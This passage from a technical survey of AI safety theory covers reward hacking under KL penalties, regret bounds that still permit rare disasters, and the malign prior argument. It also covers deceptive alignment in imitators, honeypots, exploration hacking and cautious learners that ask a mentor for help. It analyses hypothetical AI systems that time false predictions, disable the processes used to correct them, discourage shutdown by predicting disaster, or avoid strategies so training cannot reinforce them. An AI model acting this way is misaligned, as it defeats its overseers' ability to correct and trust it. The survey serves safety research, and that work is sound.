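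With a KL penalty and the exaggerated scores, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base model, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in a second experiment, where the large errors came from the reward model itself and the policy searched for nonsensical token sequences that the reward model scores highly.

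Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence as a remedy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of policy(x)/base(x) over the policy's responses, whereas Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few huge ratios affect it much more. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the expected reward when the reward's tails fall in a broad family that includes many heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off instead of collapsing.

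If a base model gives a catastrophic action a probability of one in a billion, a policy held to a KL limit of 0.1 nats can take that action with a probability of up to 0.7%, while the same limit on Rényi divergence keeps it to about one in 100,000. If a learned base model wrongly gives the action 9.5%, switching from KL to Rényi helps much less, lowering the policy's maximum probability only from 25% to 19%.

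Researchers have also tried to make the reward itself harder to exploit:

- *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. The KL penalty helped a lot with the ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one.
- *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy have little effect on the training objective and the reward tends to be more accurate. This worked better than a KL penalty across its experiments with language models.
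- *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response, which can't exceed 1.

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce a new error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. Their example is a trading agent whose capped reward gives it no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, a monitor trained on a capped loss would treat a loss of 1,000,000 like a much smaller one.

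### Constant regret for the top-ranked response

Some guarantees for RLHF get better when we measure decisions instead of probabilities. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, studies online RLHF, in which the policy keeps generating responses for people to compare. After each comparison, the learner refits the reward model by log loss and updates the policy with the exponential formula given earlier. The reward model assumes that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability

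1/(1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two responses. The results also cover an online form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The usual measure is KL-regularised regret, which compares the learner's policy with the policy it would have if it knew the true reward. In one round it equals

β · KL(learner's policy‖ideal policy)

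Wu and colleagues showed earlier that total regret grows at most like ln T over T rounds. Kang instead measures *temperature-zero regret*, the true reward of the best response minus that of the response with the highest learned reward. Under certain conditions, the expected total of this regret stays below a constant however long learning continues.

If two responses have a true reward difference of 1, the base model gives each a probability of one half, and β = 1, then the ideal policy gives the better response a probability of 73%. A learner that estimates the difference as 0.8 gives it 69%, and its KL-regularised regret is 0.004. If the estimate improves to 0.98, the regret falls to 0.00004, but it never quite reaches zero. The estimation error typically shrinks like 1/√t after t comparisons, and KL divergence scales with the square of the error, so the regret in round t is of order 1/t.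 The total over T rounds therefore grows like ln T.

Temperature-zero regret is zero for both estimates because the learner ranks the better response first in both cases. Regret is positive only if the estimated difference has the wrong sign. The probability of that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so these probabilities have a finite sum. Bounds for a monitor improve in a similar way when no true risk is close to the threshold.

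The same reasoning applies to a fixed set of comparisons between responses from the base model. Kang proves that the number of comparisons needed to keep expected regret at or below ε grows like ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε for the KL-regularised measure.

Kang searched for a problem in which the best of six possible responses was always clearly better than the second best. In a 200-round simulation of this problem, temperature-zero regret per round was close to zero well before round 100, and the total levelled off. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not meet all its conditions, because the learner's class of reward functions included one that gives every response the same reward.

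Those conditions are strong. The true reward must belong to the learner's class, and for every prompt, every reward function in the class must score one response above all others by at least some fixed margin. The constant can also be enormous. For pairwise comparisons in the online case, the bound contains a factor of e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward in the class. With B = 5 and β = 1, this is about 2 × 10^17. The factor is there because the policy may rarely generate the responses that would reveal an error.

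Temperature-zero regret also excludes the randomly sampled responses that people see while the policy is learning. It measures only the regret of the response that the learned reward ranks highest. Choosing that response is the strongest possible optimisation of the learned reward, and it works here because the learned reward eventually ranks the best response first. If the reward model permanently ranked one rare, bad response above all others, the learner would choose it every time, and total regret would grow in proportion to T.

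## Bounded total error and irreversible decisions

Several of the guarantees so far keep the total loss below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. That is enough if the operator can absorb every loss, but it may not be if one of them is an irreversible disaster.

### Five disasters within the limit

If a Bayes mixture gives the true model a prior weight of 2^-100, its total excess log loss is at most 69.3 nats. Suppose each request is certain to be either harmless or disastrous, and the true model always assigns probability 1 to the correct outcome. Each disaster to which the mixture gave a probability of one in a million then adds 13.8 nats of excess loss, so the limit allows five of them.

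Suppose the mixture contains the true model and five wrong ones. All six are right about harmless requests. Model 1 gives the first disaster a probability of zero. Model 2 predicts the first disaster but gives the second a probability of zero, and so on up to model 5, which is wrong only about the fifth. Model 1 has almost all the prior weight. Each later model has 2^-20 times the weight of the one before it, and the true model comes last.

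Every model except model 1 predicts the first disaster, but their combined weight is only 2^-20, or just under one in a million. When the disaster happens, model 1's weight falls to zero and the weights of the others rise by a factor of 2^20. Model 2 now has almost all the weight, and the pattern repeats.

| Disaster | Mixture's forecast | True model's weight before | True model's weight after | Total excess log loss (nats) |
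|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-20 | 2^-100 | 2^-80 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 2^-20 | 2^-80 | 2^-60 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 2^-20 | 2^-60 | 2^-40 | 41.6 |
| 4 | 2^-20 | 2^-40 | 2^-20 | 55.5 |
| 5 | 2^-20 | 2^-20 | 1 | 69.3 |

A sixth error of this size is impossible, because it would raise the true model's weight above 1. But by then an operator with C = 1,000,000 has allowed all five disasters and lost 5 million, while an informed operator would have blocked them and lost 5. This regret of about 5 million is well within Hutter's bound, which is about 139 million when rescaled to these stakes.

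Any number of harmless requests can separate the disasters. All six models make the same predictions on harmless requests, so a million of them in a row would not change the weights. The operator could see years without a disaster and still have no evidence about the next one.

Higher stakes make the operator more cautious, but the number of disasters that the error bound allows falls only inversely with the logarithm of C. The bound allows 15 disasters when C is 100 and three when C is a billion, so the total loss rises from 1,500 to 3 billion. By dominance, the mixture's forecast of a disaster that is certain to happen can never be below 2^-100. To rule out every disaster using this limit alone, the operator would have to block anything with a forecast of 2^-100 or more, which is the best response only if C is about 10^30.

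If the first disaster ends the run, the mixture's total stays at 13.9 nats, a fifth of the theorem's bound, and the improvement that would have followed never happens.

### Low-stakes alignment

Someone who can tolerate a few errors is in a much better position. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed solving that case first. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters.

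The formal version considers an AI that makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned model would from then on. Two numbers describe the stakes:

- ρ is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, or the most that a single decision can matter.
- k is the latency, the number of steps before data from a decision can influence the AI's behaviour.

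The goal is then

utility of an aligned model − utility of the actual AI ≤ constant · ρk√T

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe the stakes as low when ρk, roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect, is small relative to the total value at stake.

Christiano's argument starts by assuming a perfect objective, meaning that we can compute Uₜ and train on it. Let Vₜ be the expected utility if the actual AI makes the first t decisions and an aligned model makes the rest. The AI's total regret is

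V₀ − V_T = Σₜ (Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ)

Each term is the effect of a single decision, so it is at most ρ. This turns a long interaction into a series of one-step problems, each in a situation the AI actually reaches. DAgger's bound uses the same idea, with the demonstrator taking over after a mistake.

The next premise comes from online learning. For convex losses, stochastic gradient descent has a regret of order √T on any sequence of inputs, even if their distribution changes. When new kinds of input appear, the AI may do badly for a while, but those failures become training data and its behaviour improves. Nobody has to anticipate the difficult inputs or check every decision, although Christiano notes that checking a random 1% would make the regret bound 100 times larger.

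Suppose ρ is 1, k is 100 and the unknown constant is 1. The bound over a million decisions is then 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it falls to 0.01 per decision. If ρ is 1,000,000 instead, the bound falls to 1 per decision only after 10^16 decisions.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, so no such theorem applies to them and this step of the argument is heuristic. Christiano expects a similar bound relative to the best model that training can find. If gradient descent misses the optimum, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike. Anyone proposing an alignment method must already explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano thinks this is most of what is needed for the regret bound. He also considered the experiments known at the time broadly consistent with such a bound.

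Computing Uₜ is also unrealistic, since some consequences take years to appear. Christiano would settle for doing as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what we know. The low-stakes case isolates the problem of finding a good objective, but does not make it easy, even by this standard. If people can't understand what an AI is doing, things can get worse through thousands of small steps, none of which looks bad enough to correct.

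It leaves out the case in which a failure prevents its own correction. Christiano's example is a model that responds to unfamiliar inputs by disabling the process people rely on to correct its failures. The latency k is then unlimited and ρ is as large as all the damage the AI could go on to do, so the bound still holds but doesn't rule out losing everything.

A good record does not rule out this possibility. One commenter pointed out to Christiano that if a system's regret is 1,000 below the proven bound, it could get the next 1,000 questions wrong and still satisfy the bound. Christiano agreed, and added that developers can't use up that margin during training, because they would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. He responded by using the guarantee only for averages over very long runs, in which 1,000 wrong answers hardly matter.

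Buhl and colleagues try to design a deployment that meets the low-stakes condition. Their hypothetical AI does research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Training continues throughout, using debates between two AI systems to reward honest answers. If training holds the error rate below some ε, the remaining claim is that errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

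This last claim is about the deployment, and a regret bound can't establish it. If ε is 0.1%, we can expect about one bad paper in 1,000. A flawed speed-up for training code might waste a week of work. A false finding that a new monitoring method is safe could be much worse if developers remove the old monitor before anyone finds the flaw. Buhl and colleagues consider it plausible that their setting is low-stakes, given good security and a system that is only slightly superhuman, but they do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

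### Hypotheses that time their errors

We chose the wrong models in the five-disaster example by hand. The *malign prior* argument, also due to Christiano, gives a reason why a simplicity-weighted mixture might contain similar models without anyone choosing them.

A mixture over all computable processes includes programs that simulate entire universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere make decisions using such a mixture. If they control their program's output, they can gain influence by predicting correctly for a long time, then use it by giving a false prediction just before an important decision. They would need no causal contact with our world to do this.

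This matters only if the program has enough prior weight. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls our universe Predictoria and the beings' universe Adversaria. A program for the data we observe has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and where the data come from. A program for Adversaria specifies Adversaria's physics and starting conditions and points to one of the beings' simulations. The beings and their plans need no extra bits, because they evolve from the physics.

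Adversaria may even have an advantage over a direct description, which has to exclude places like the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, where the data could in principle come from. The beings are interested only in places where someone makes decisions, so they exclude the rest automatically. Wyeth reduces the question to whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than the location of our predictor does.

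The advantage a malign program needs depends on the stakes. Suppose its predictions match the true model's until a disaster that the true model gives probability 1 and the malign program gives probability 0. If only these two models have much weight, the mixture's probability of disaster is the true model's share of the weight. For the operator to allow the request, the malign program must have about C times the true model's weight, which means it must be about 20 bits shorter when C is 1,000,000, or 7 bits shorter when C is 100.

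Two commenters under Wyeth's post disagreed about whether the log-loss bound rules this out. One proposed a computable version of the mixture, restricted to programs below a certain length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the class by at most that predictor's length in bits. The commenter gave this bound as a reason to expect this mixture to generalise well and have no goals of its own.

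The other commenter replied that a program with goals can have very low average error and still choose when to make its few false predictions. The bound does not prevent this, as the five-disaster example shows. The commenter also mentioned predictions about actions the operator is unlikely to take. If a program falsely predicts that switching the system off would be disastrous, the operator may never try it. The false prediction then adds no log loss, so the limit of 69.3 nats does not restrict how often the program can repeat it.

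The number five also depends on using the whole mixture. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen pointed out that the error limit is logarithmic in 1/w for a full Bayes mixture but proportional to 1/w for a learner that acts only on its most probable model. If each wrong model errs once, at a different time, such a learner may have to rule them out one by one. With w = 2^-100, it could make about 10^30 errors. In a full mixture, the other models would outvote the one that errs, unless many err at the same time. Christiano thinks training a neural network is more like searching for one good model than averaging all of them.

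Cohen considered the worst case for such a learner implausible because most wrong models make mistakes early and often, so the data rule out many of them at once. Models that err on purpose would also tend to choose the same especially important moments, so a single error would rule out a large group. Christiano doubted that this would continue once only competent models were left, because each would err very rarely and might avoid moments when the others were likely to be caught.

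They also disagreed about the prior weights. Christiano gave significant probability to malign models having at least 2^100 times the weight of the true one. If the models take a trillion bits to describe, a malign model would need to be shorter by only one part in 10 billion. Cohen's best guess was that malign models are longer than honest ones, because a malign model has to compute the truth and also compute when to depart from it. Removing the second task should leave a shorter program.

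Christiano replied that part of a program, written out separately, can be longer than the whole program. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, as a small compressed file can unpack into a large one. A malign model might find the truth by reasoning in a way that is easier to describe than the truth itself. Christiano added that if we could always extract that reasoning and use it directly, we could choose the simplest model and would need no further solution.

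Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, object to a different step. To reproduce our data, the beings have to pick our world from all the important and exploitable worlds they might want to influence. A simpler hypothesis is that the data come from a random world of that kind, with no beings involved. It also ignores unimportant places, and both hypotheses still need to specify which world and location the data come from. Cohen and Hutter conclude that adding the beings only lengthens the description. This objection is strong if "important and exploitable" is easy to define directly, but the malign prior argument works best if the shortest way to define such worlds is to evolve someone who recognises them.

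Wyeth now thinks that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal mixture is probably not malign in practice. The argument requires Adversaria to be simple, to evolve intelligent life fairly early and to have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must also care about influencing other universes and perhaps coordinate with others trying to do the same. Adversaria's weight in the mixture falls each time an important moment passes without interference, although it may fall slowly. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of LessWrong posts, shows that people have debated the question there since at least 2018.

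These estimates concern programs that simulate universes, but a mixture can contain badly timed errors for more ordinary reasons. Model 1 in the five-disaster example need not have goals, and might just be unable to represent that type of disaster.

### Is imitation existentially safe?

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An advanced imitation learner is likely to imitate people well, whereas an AI that took control and let humanity die out would be such a poor imitation of a person that anyone could tell the difference.

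The argument depends most on this last premise. It is plausible for typical behaviour, but here it has to cover every moment at which the imitator could take control. Suppose there is one such moment, and that the demonstrator would certainly not take control but the imitator would with probability 99%. If the moment occurs in the training data, the imitator's excess log loss is 4.6 nats, a small part of the 69.3-nat limit. If it doesn't, the excess is zero. The failure would be easy to recognise once it happened, but training would not necessarily have prevented it.

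When errors do not depend on the moment, the log-loss theorem bounds the probability of departing from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, the true policy has a prior weight of 2^-100, and the training data are a billion independent examples. If we stop training at a random point, the expected excess log loss on a new example is at most 69.3 divided by a billion. The probability of departing from the demonstrator even once in a million actions is therefore at most 6.9%, and most departures would be harmless.

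That result requires the new situations to come from the same distribution as the examples. An imitator that behaves differently once it has access to a bank account or a power grid can have exactly the same training loss as one that doesn't. Cohen and Hutter therefore need some other reason to expect that this won't happen, and most of their paper is a response to arguments that it will.

One of these arguments concerns *deceptive alignment*. In this scenario, a goal-directed part of the network, which Cohen and Hutter call the subagent, detects that it is in training. It imitates people so that training leaves its goals unchanged, then pursues those goals after deployment. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, mainly for reinforcement learning.

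Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why it is unlikely in an imitator. One is that, to make such a plan, the subagent has to believe that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how its parameters change and that it will go on to act in the world. These beliefs don't help it predict a human's next action. A subagent that treats its world as ending when the current computation ends would predict just as well and have a simpler model of what its actions do.

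They give a similar reply to an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that a good predictor has to decide where to direct its attention, and that a goal-directed process making these decisions might look for more computing power in the outside world. They reply that the process has only observed its choices affecting the computation around it. It needs a good model of the outside world to predict people, but that model need not include any way for its own choices to change that world.

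Their other objection to deceptive alignment is that training would erode the subagent. Part of the network has to work out what a human would do. During training, the subagent only approves that output, which a constant "yes" would do equally well. Updates that improve the imitation will also change the subagent's parameters, and it can barely control those changes because its only useful choice is to approve. Even if the two parts share parameters, the ability that training doesn't use should decline, as a network's ability to identify musicians would if it were now trained only on pictures.

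Log loss does not provide this pressure by itself. "Always approve" and "approve except in one rare situation" have the same loss on data that don't contain the situation. Cohen and Hutter rely on a preference for simpler functions and on parameters drifting when nothing keeps them in place. Both are reasonable expectations, but neither follows from a bound on predictive error. Cohen and Hutter say that the argument about wearing away is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture.

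Some of their other replies depend less on such details. David Krueger suggested that an imitator might learn to achieve a human's goal optimally, because optimal behaviour can be simpler to describe than human behaviour. Cohen and Hutter answer that no human has ever seized the world just to make sure of completing a task, and that a model that acts like a human in most contexts and optimally in a few would be an awkward explanation of the whole dataset. Gwern Branwen imagined an AI that mistakes its own text for a story about a machine taking over and continues the plot. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful imitation of such a story wouldn't contain a working plan.

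These replies make it less likely that ordinary imitation would produce a competent takeover. They do not cover smaller disasters, which people do cause. An imitator that copies people perfectly will also copy their rare, terrible decisions. If developers run many fast copies, a decision that people make one time in a million can happen every day.

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term to maximize reward, and they consider such agents a serious extinction risk. Their conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to a language model trained first to imitate text and then with reinforcement learning.

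### Evidence about concentrated errors

An average score on ordinary data can't show whether a model's remaining errors are spread out or concentrated. In the five-disaster example, the true model and the five wrong ones have identical log loss on every test that contains no disaster. To find out, researchers need data in which large errors can appear, or a way to examine the largest errors separately.

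In Chen, Huang and colleagues' graph reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse even as KL divergence improved, so the total error shrank while more of it came from large individual mistakes. This is direct evidence that a trained transformer's errors don't have to shrink evenly. However, the task was small and artificial, and the mistakes had nothing to do with anyone's goals.

Optimisation can also concentrate a model's departures from human behaviour. In the Mixtral experiment, the agents used most of their divergence budget in the first few messages. The reward favoured using it at particular moments, which training on log loss alone does not do, so the experiment is better evidence about agents trained by reinforcement learning than about pure imitators.

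Neither result shows that models contain hypotheses that wait for an important moment. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to test this more directly. Researchers can use *honeypots*, which are staged situations in which a model appears to have a chance to misbehave. They can also try to find "bad contexts", in which a model would answer the same question differently, or deliberately train models to misbehave and check whether their methods detect it.

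If a model passes 3,000 independent honeypots, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of that kind. This is useful evidence against random errors, but much weaker evidence about a model that can tell a honeypot from a real opportunity, because such a model could pass every test and still fail when the opportunity is real. A similar problem affects training. Buhl and colleagues worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. They expect that ruling it out will require new methods for examining a model's internals, since an honest model and one that is avoiding certain strategies can both behave well during training.

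## Guarantees stated for harm itself

A limit on total error doesn't restrict when the errors happen, and one error at the wrong moment can be a disaster. Several researchers have instead proved bounds on the probability of disaster. Most of their algorithms let a learner act only while its plausible models agree, and otherwise make it ask for help or do nothing.

### An imitator that underestimates

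*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that learns while it acts, in a world that never resets. At each step, the imitator either chooses an action itself or queries the demonstrator, who then chooses. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and updates it only on the demonstrator's choices.

The imitator uses only the top models. It ranks all models by posterior weight and puts a model in the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any top model gives that action, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

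Suppose an imitator is learning to copy a human reviewer and has two top models. For the current request, one model gives blocking a probability of 0.9 and allowing 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator blocks with probability 0.6, allows with probability 0.1 and asks the reviewer with probability 0.3.

As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take any given action on its own than the demonstrator is. A bad model can make the imitator ask the demonstrator more often, but can't make it take a bad action. In a Bayes mixture, bad models can outweigh the true one, which is how the mixture allowed five disasters in the earlier example.

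The true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. With w = 1% and α = 0.001%, that is 99.9%. A smaller α is safer but lets in more models, so the imitator asks more often. Let θₜ be the probability of a query at step t and A the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ (A/α³) · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, queries become rarer, though they may never stop. For two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is 4.8 × 10^18, which would allow a query at each of the first 4.8 × 10^18 steps. If α is a fixed fraction of w, the bound grows like 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better bound exists. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which can quickly raise the true model's weight if many wrong models err early.

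In a small test, the imitator needed far fewer queries than the bound allows. It learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consisted of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The class contained about 531,000 models of the demonstrator, and α was 10^-14. A client would quit once the evidence that the recommendations were wrong passed 100 to 1.

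Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. If all the models started with equal weight, the theorem's limit would be 2 × 10^50.

### Events the demonstrator would avoid

Most of the bounds in earlier sections multiply an error by C, the largest possible loss. Cohen and colleagues instead bound the probability of a bad event, so C does not appear in their bound. They argue that no fixed limit on losses is realistic, because things can always get worse, and that when people never do something, there may be an arbitrarily good reason.

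Let B be any event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let s be the query bound above. As long as the true model stays in the top set, the probability of B under the imitator is, for very small p, at most roughly

t²s/(ln(1/p))³

If the demonstrator would never cause B, the bound is zero. Otherwise, the bound falls extremely slowly as p decreases. Squaring p, for example from 10^-9 to 10^-18, divides the bound by at most eight. With the numbers above, the bound for a single step is below 1 only when p is below about e^(−1.7 million).

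A direct argument gives a better limit for runs with few queries. At each step, the imitator takes a given action on its own with at most the demonstrator's probability, and with probability θ it lets the demonstrator choose, so the action's total probability is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over a run. If the query probabilities in a run never add up to more than 3, no event can become more than e³, or about 20, times as likely as under the demonstrator. That would be acceptable even with very high stakes if the demonstrator's own risk were low enough. In the restaurant test, however, the query probabilities add up to about 487, and the resulting limit of e^487 is too large to be useful.

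Cohen and colleagues also bound KL(imitator's runs‖demonstrator's runs), the direction that log-loss training does not bound. Their bound grows like t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average KL per step tends to zero.

These results assume that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post where Cohen presented the imitator, Kosoy pointed out that a user's action and the same action by an AI are physically different events. An attacker might exploit the difference.

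### How many queries safety takes

The wrong models in the restaurant test soon make mistakes, which lowers their weights. Christiano described a much harder case in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are N decisions and N hypotheses about the demonstrator, only one of which is true. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action, and only the true one predicts a different action. On each of the other decisions, only one bad hypothesis fails to predict the right action.

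On each decision, therefore, one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest and might be the true one, so the learner has to query on all N decisions. With equal prior weights, N is 1/w. Cohen agreed that the learner can need this many queries and added that the bound in the paper is worse.

Kosoy replied with an algorithm whose cost depends on how much weight the malign hypotheses have. It assumes two possible actions and deterministic hypotheses. We also have to know that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign ones together have at most ε. The learner discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ, and later every hypothesis that makes a mistake. Let p₀ and p₁ be the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that recommend action 0 and action 1. The rule is:

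- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, take action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, take action 1.
- Otherwise, query the user.

Malign hypotheses can't reverse a gap of more than ε, so the other hypotheses alone would have led to the same choice. Kosoy assumes that this choice is safe.

While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner queries only if the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half the weight. The weight therefore falls to around ε after about log₂(1/ε) queries. After that, each query removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so this stage takes about ε/δ queries. If δ is 2^-100 and the malign hypotheses have 1,000 times the weight of the true one, the total is about 1,100 queries.

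Christiano accepted this result for deterministic demonstrators. For random ones, he expected the number of queries to grow with the square of ε/δ, reaching about a million in the example. As described earlier, Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether ε/δ could be 2^100. If it is, even the deterministic case would take about 10^30 queries.

The number of malign models matters as well as their total weight. Cohen observed that one query is enough to stop a single malign model, even if that model has n times the weight of the true one. Christiano answered that if one malign model is 100 bits shorter than the true model, there should be about 2^100 malign models shorter than the true one, because we can pad the first with useless bits.

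Christiano also argued that a limited number of queries could not stop so many models. Suppose two billion competent models each wait for a good moment to err, and the demonstrator can answer only a billion queries. Then, as Christiano pointed out, at least one of the best two billion moments has at most a one-half chance of being queried, and some model could err at that moment.

Kosoy first argued that ε/δ could be very large only if we really lived in a simulation. Kosoy later accepted that a malign hypothesis might need fewer bits than the true one to locate the predictor, as in the malign prior argument, and proposed a prior that would remove this advantage by giving every hypothesis a large fixed allowance for describing the predictor's place in the world. Christiano worried that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

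### Treating novelty as danger

The number of safety-related requests for help made by Ebtekar and Cohen's agent grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. The agent plans with a mixture over all computable environments. Its true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the mixture also allows for a reward of −M, where M is large. After a long run of good rewards, a change could improve the agent's rewards only a little but could reduce them a great deal.

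When something unprecedented happens, some programs in the mixture predict a reward of −M from then on. If the event takes K bits to describe, these programs have a combined weight of at least about 2^-K. For a large enough M, they lower the agent's expected value to below −1, and the algorithm hands control to a mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if M is at least 2^(K + c), for some constant c, the optimising part of the agent is never the first to take an action that completes the event. The expected number of times that it hands over control for safety is at most

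(M/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w)

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With γ = 0.99, w = 2^-100 and an event of 20 bits, this is about 7 billion, even if c is zero. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles it.

Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. In the long run, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times.

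The agent is uncomputable, and it treats good and bad novelty alike, so it can't achieve anything that is simple to describe but beyond the mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor without these safeguards, and a mentor who then took over might be unable to stop the successor.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use Bayesian updating. In its model, each round has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds. A learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

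Ordinary regret bounds allow the total loss to grow as long as its average per round tends to zero. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk relative to a mentor to tend to zero as the number of rounds grows.

The learner never observes the survival probabilities. It sees an input in each round and, if it asks, the mentor's action. To apply what it learns to new inputs, it relies on *local generalization*, the assumption that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. More precisely, the loss in survival probability is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs.

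Even with this assumption, no learner can succeed in general if the share of rounds with a query tends to zero. In the worst case, a learner's extra risk of catastrophe approaches 100%. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. Suppose there are two actions, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip determines which action is completely safe. The other action's risk is 1 in 20,000 at the centre of the section and falls to zero at the edges, averaging 1 in 40,000.

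A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. The risks add up to about 11.25, so its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the coin flips is certain to survive.

The task becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that standard online methods can learn. One example is a class with finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force. Plaut and colleagues use the expert algorithm Hedge to propose actions. Hedge queries the mentor at random and uses the answers to update its weights on the candidate policies, so it rarely disagrees with the mentor. The learner follows a proposal only if it has seen the mentor take the same action for a similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor. Under local generalization, any remaining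 mistake adds only a little risk.

For n-dimensional inputs, the total extra risk after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithms, and the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one dimension and constants of 1, a million rounds would give an extra risk of 0.01 and use 100,000 queries. With ten dimensions, reaching the same extra risk would take 10^42 rounds. The theorem shows that the method works in principle, but its guarantee is very weak for inputs as complex as images.

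*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward and whose actions can have permanent effects. In the simplest difficult case, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a learner can't tell which is which without help. Some earlier definitions of regret would count a learner stuck with low reward as successful, because no action available there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

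They prove that the average shortfall in reward and the share of steps with a query can both tend to zero, even without resets and with infinitely many states. The proof relies on the catastrophe guarantee holding simultaneously for every survival function that satisfies local generalization. One such function can represent the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so the learner's later situations stay similar to the mentor's.

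Kosoy proved a related result in 2019 for finitely many states and hypotheses. In that setting, the learner can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

### The most pessimistic plausible model

A guardrail can also work without asking anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose checking each action just before an agent takes it and blocking the action if the risk of harm might be too high. They use the same kind of top set as the cautious imitator, but here the models are hypotheses about the world. If α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

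true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis in the top set

The guarantee holds whenever the true hypothesis is in the set, and its posterior weight rarely falls far enough to remove it. When the data come from the true process, 1 divided by that weight does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Similarly, if a share's price doesn't rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 100 times today's price is at most 1%.

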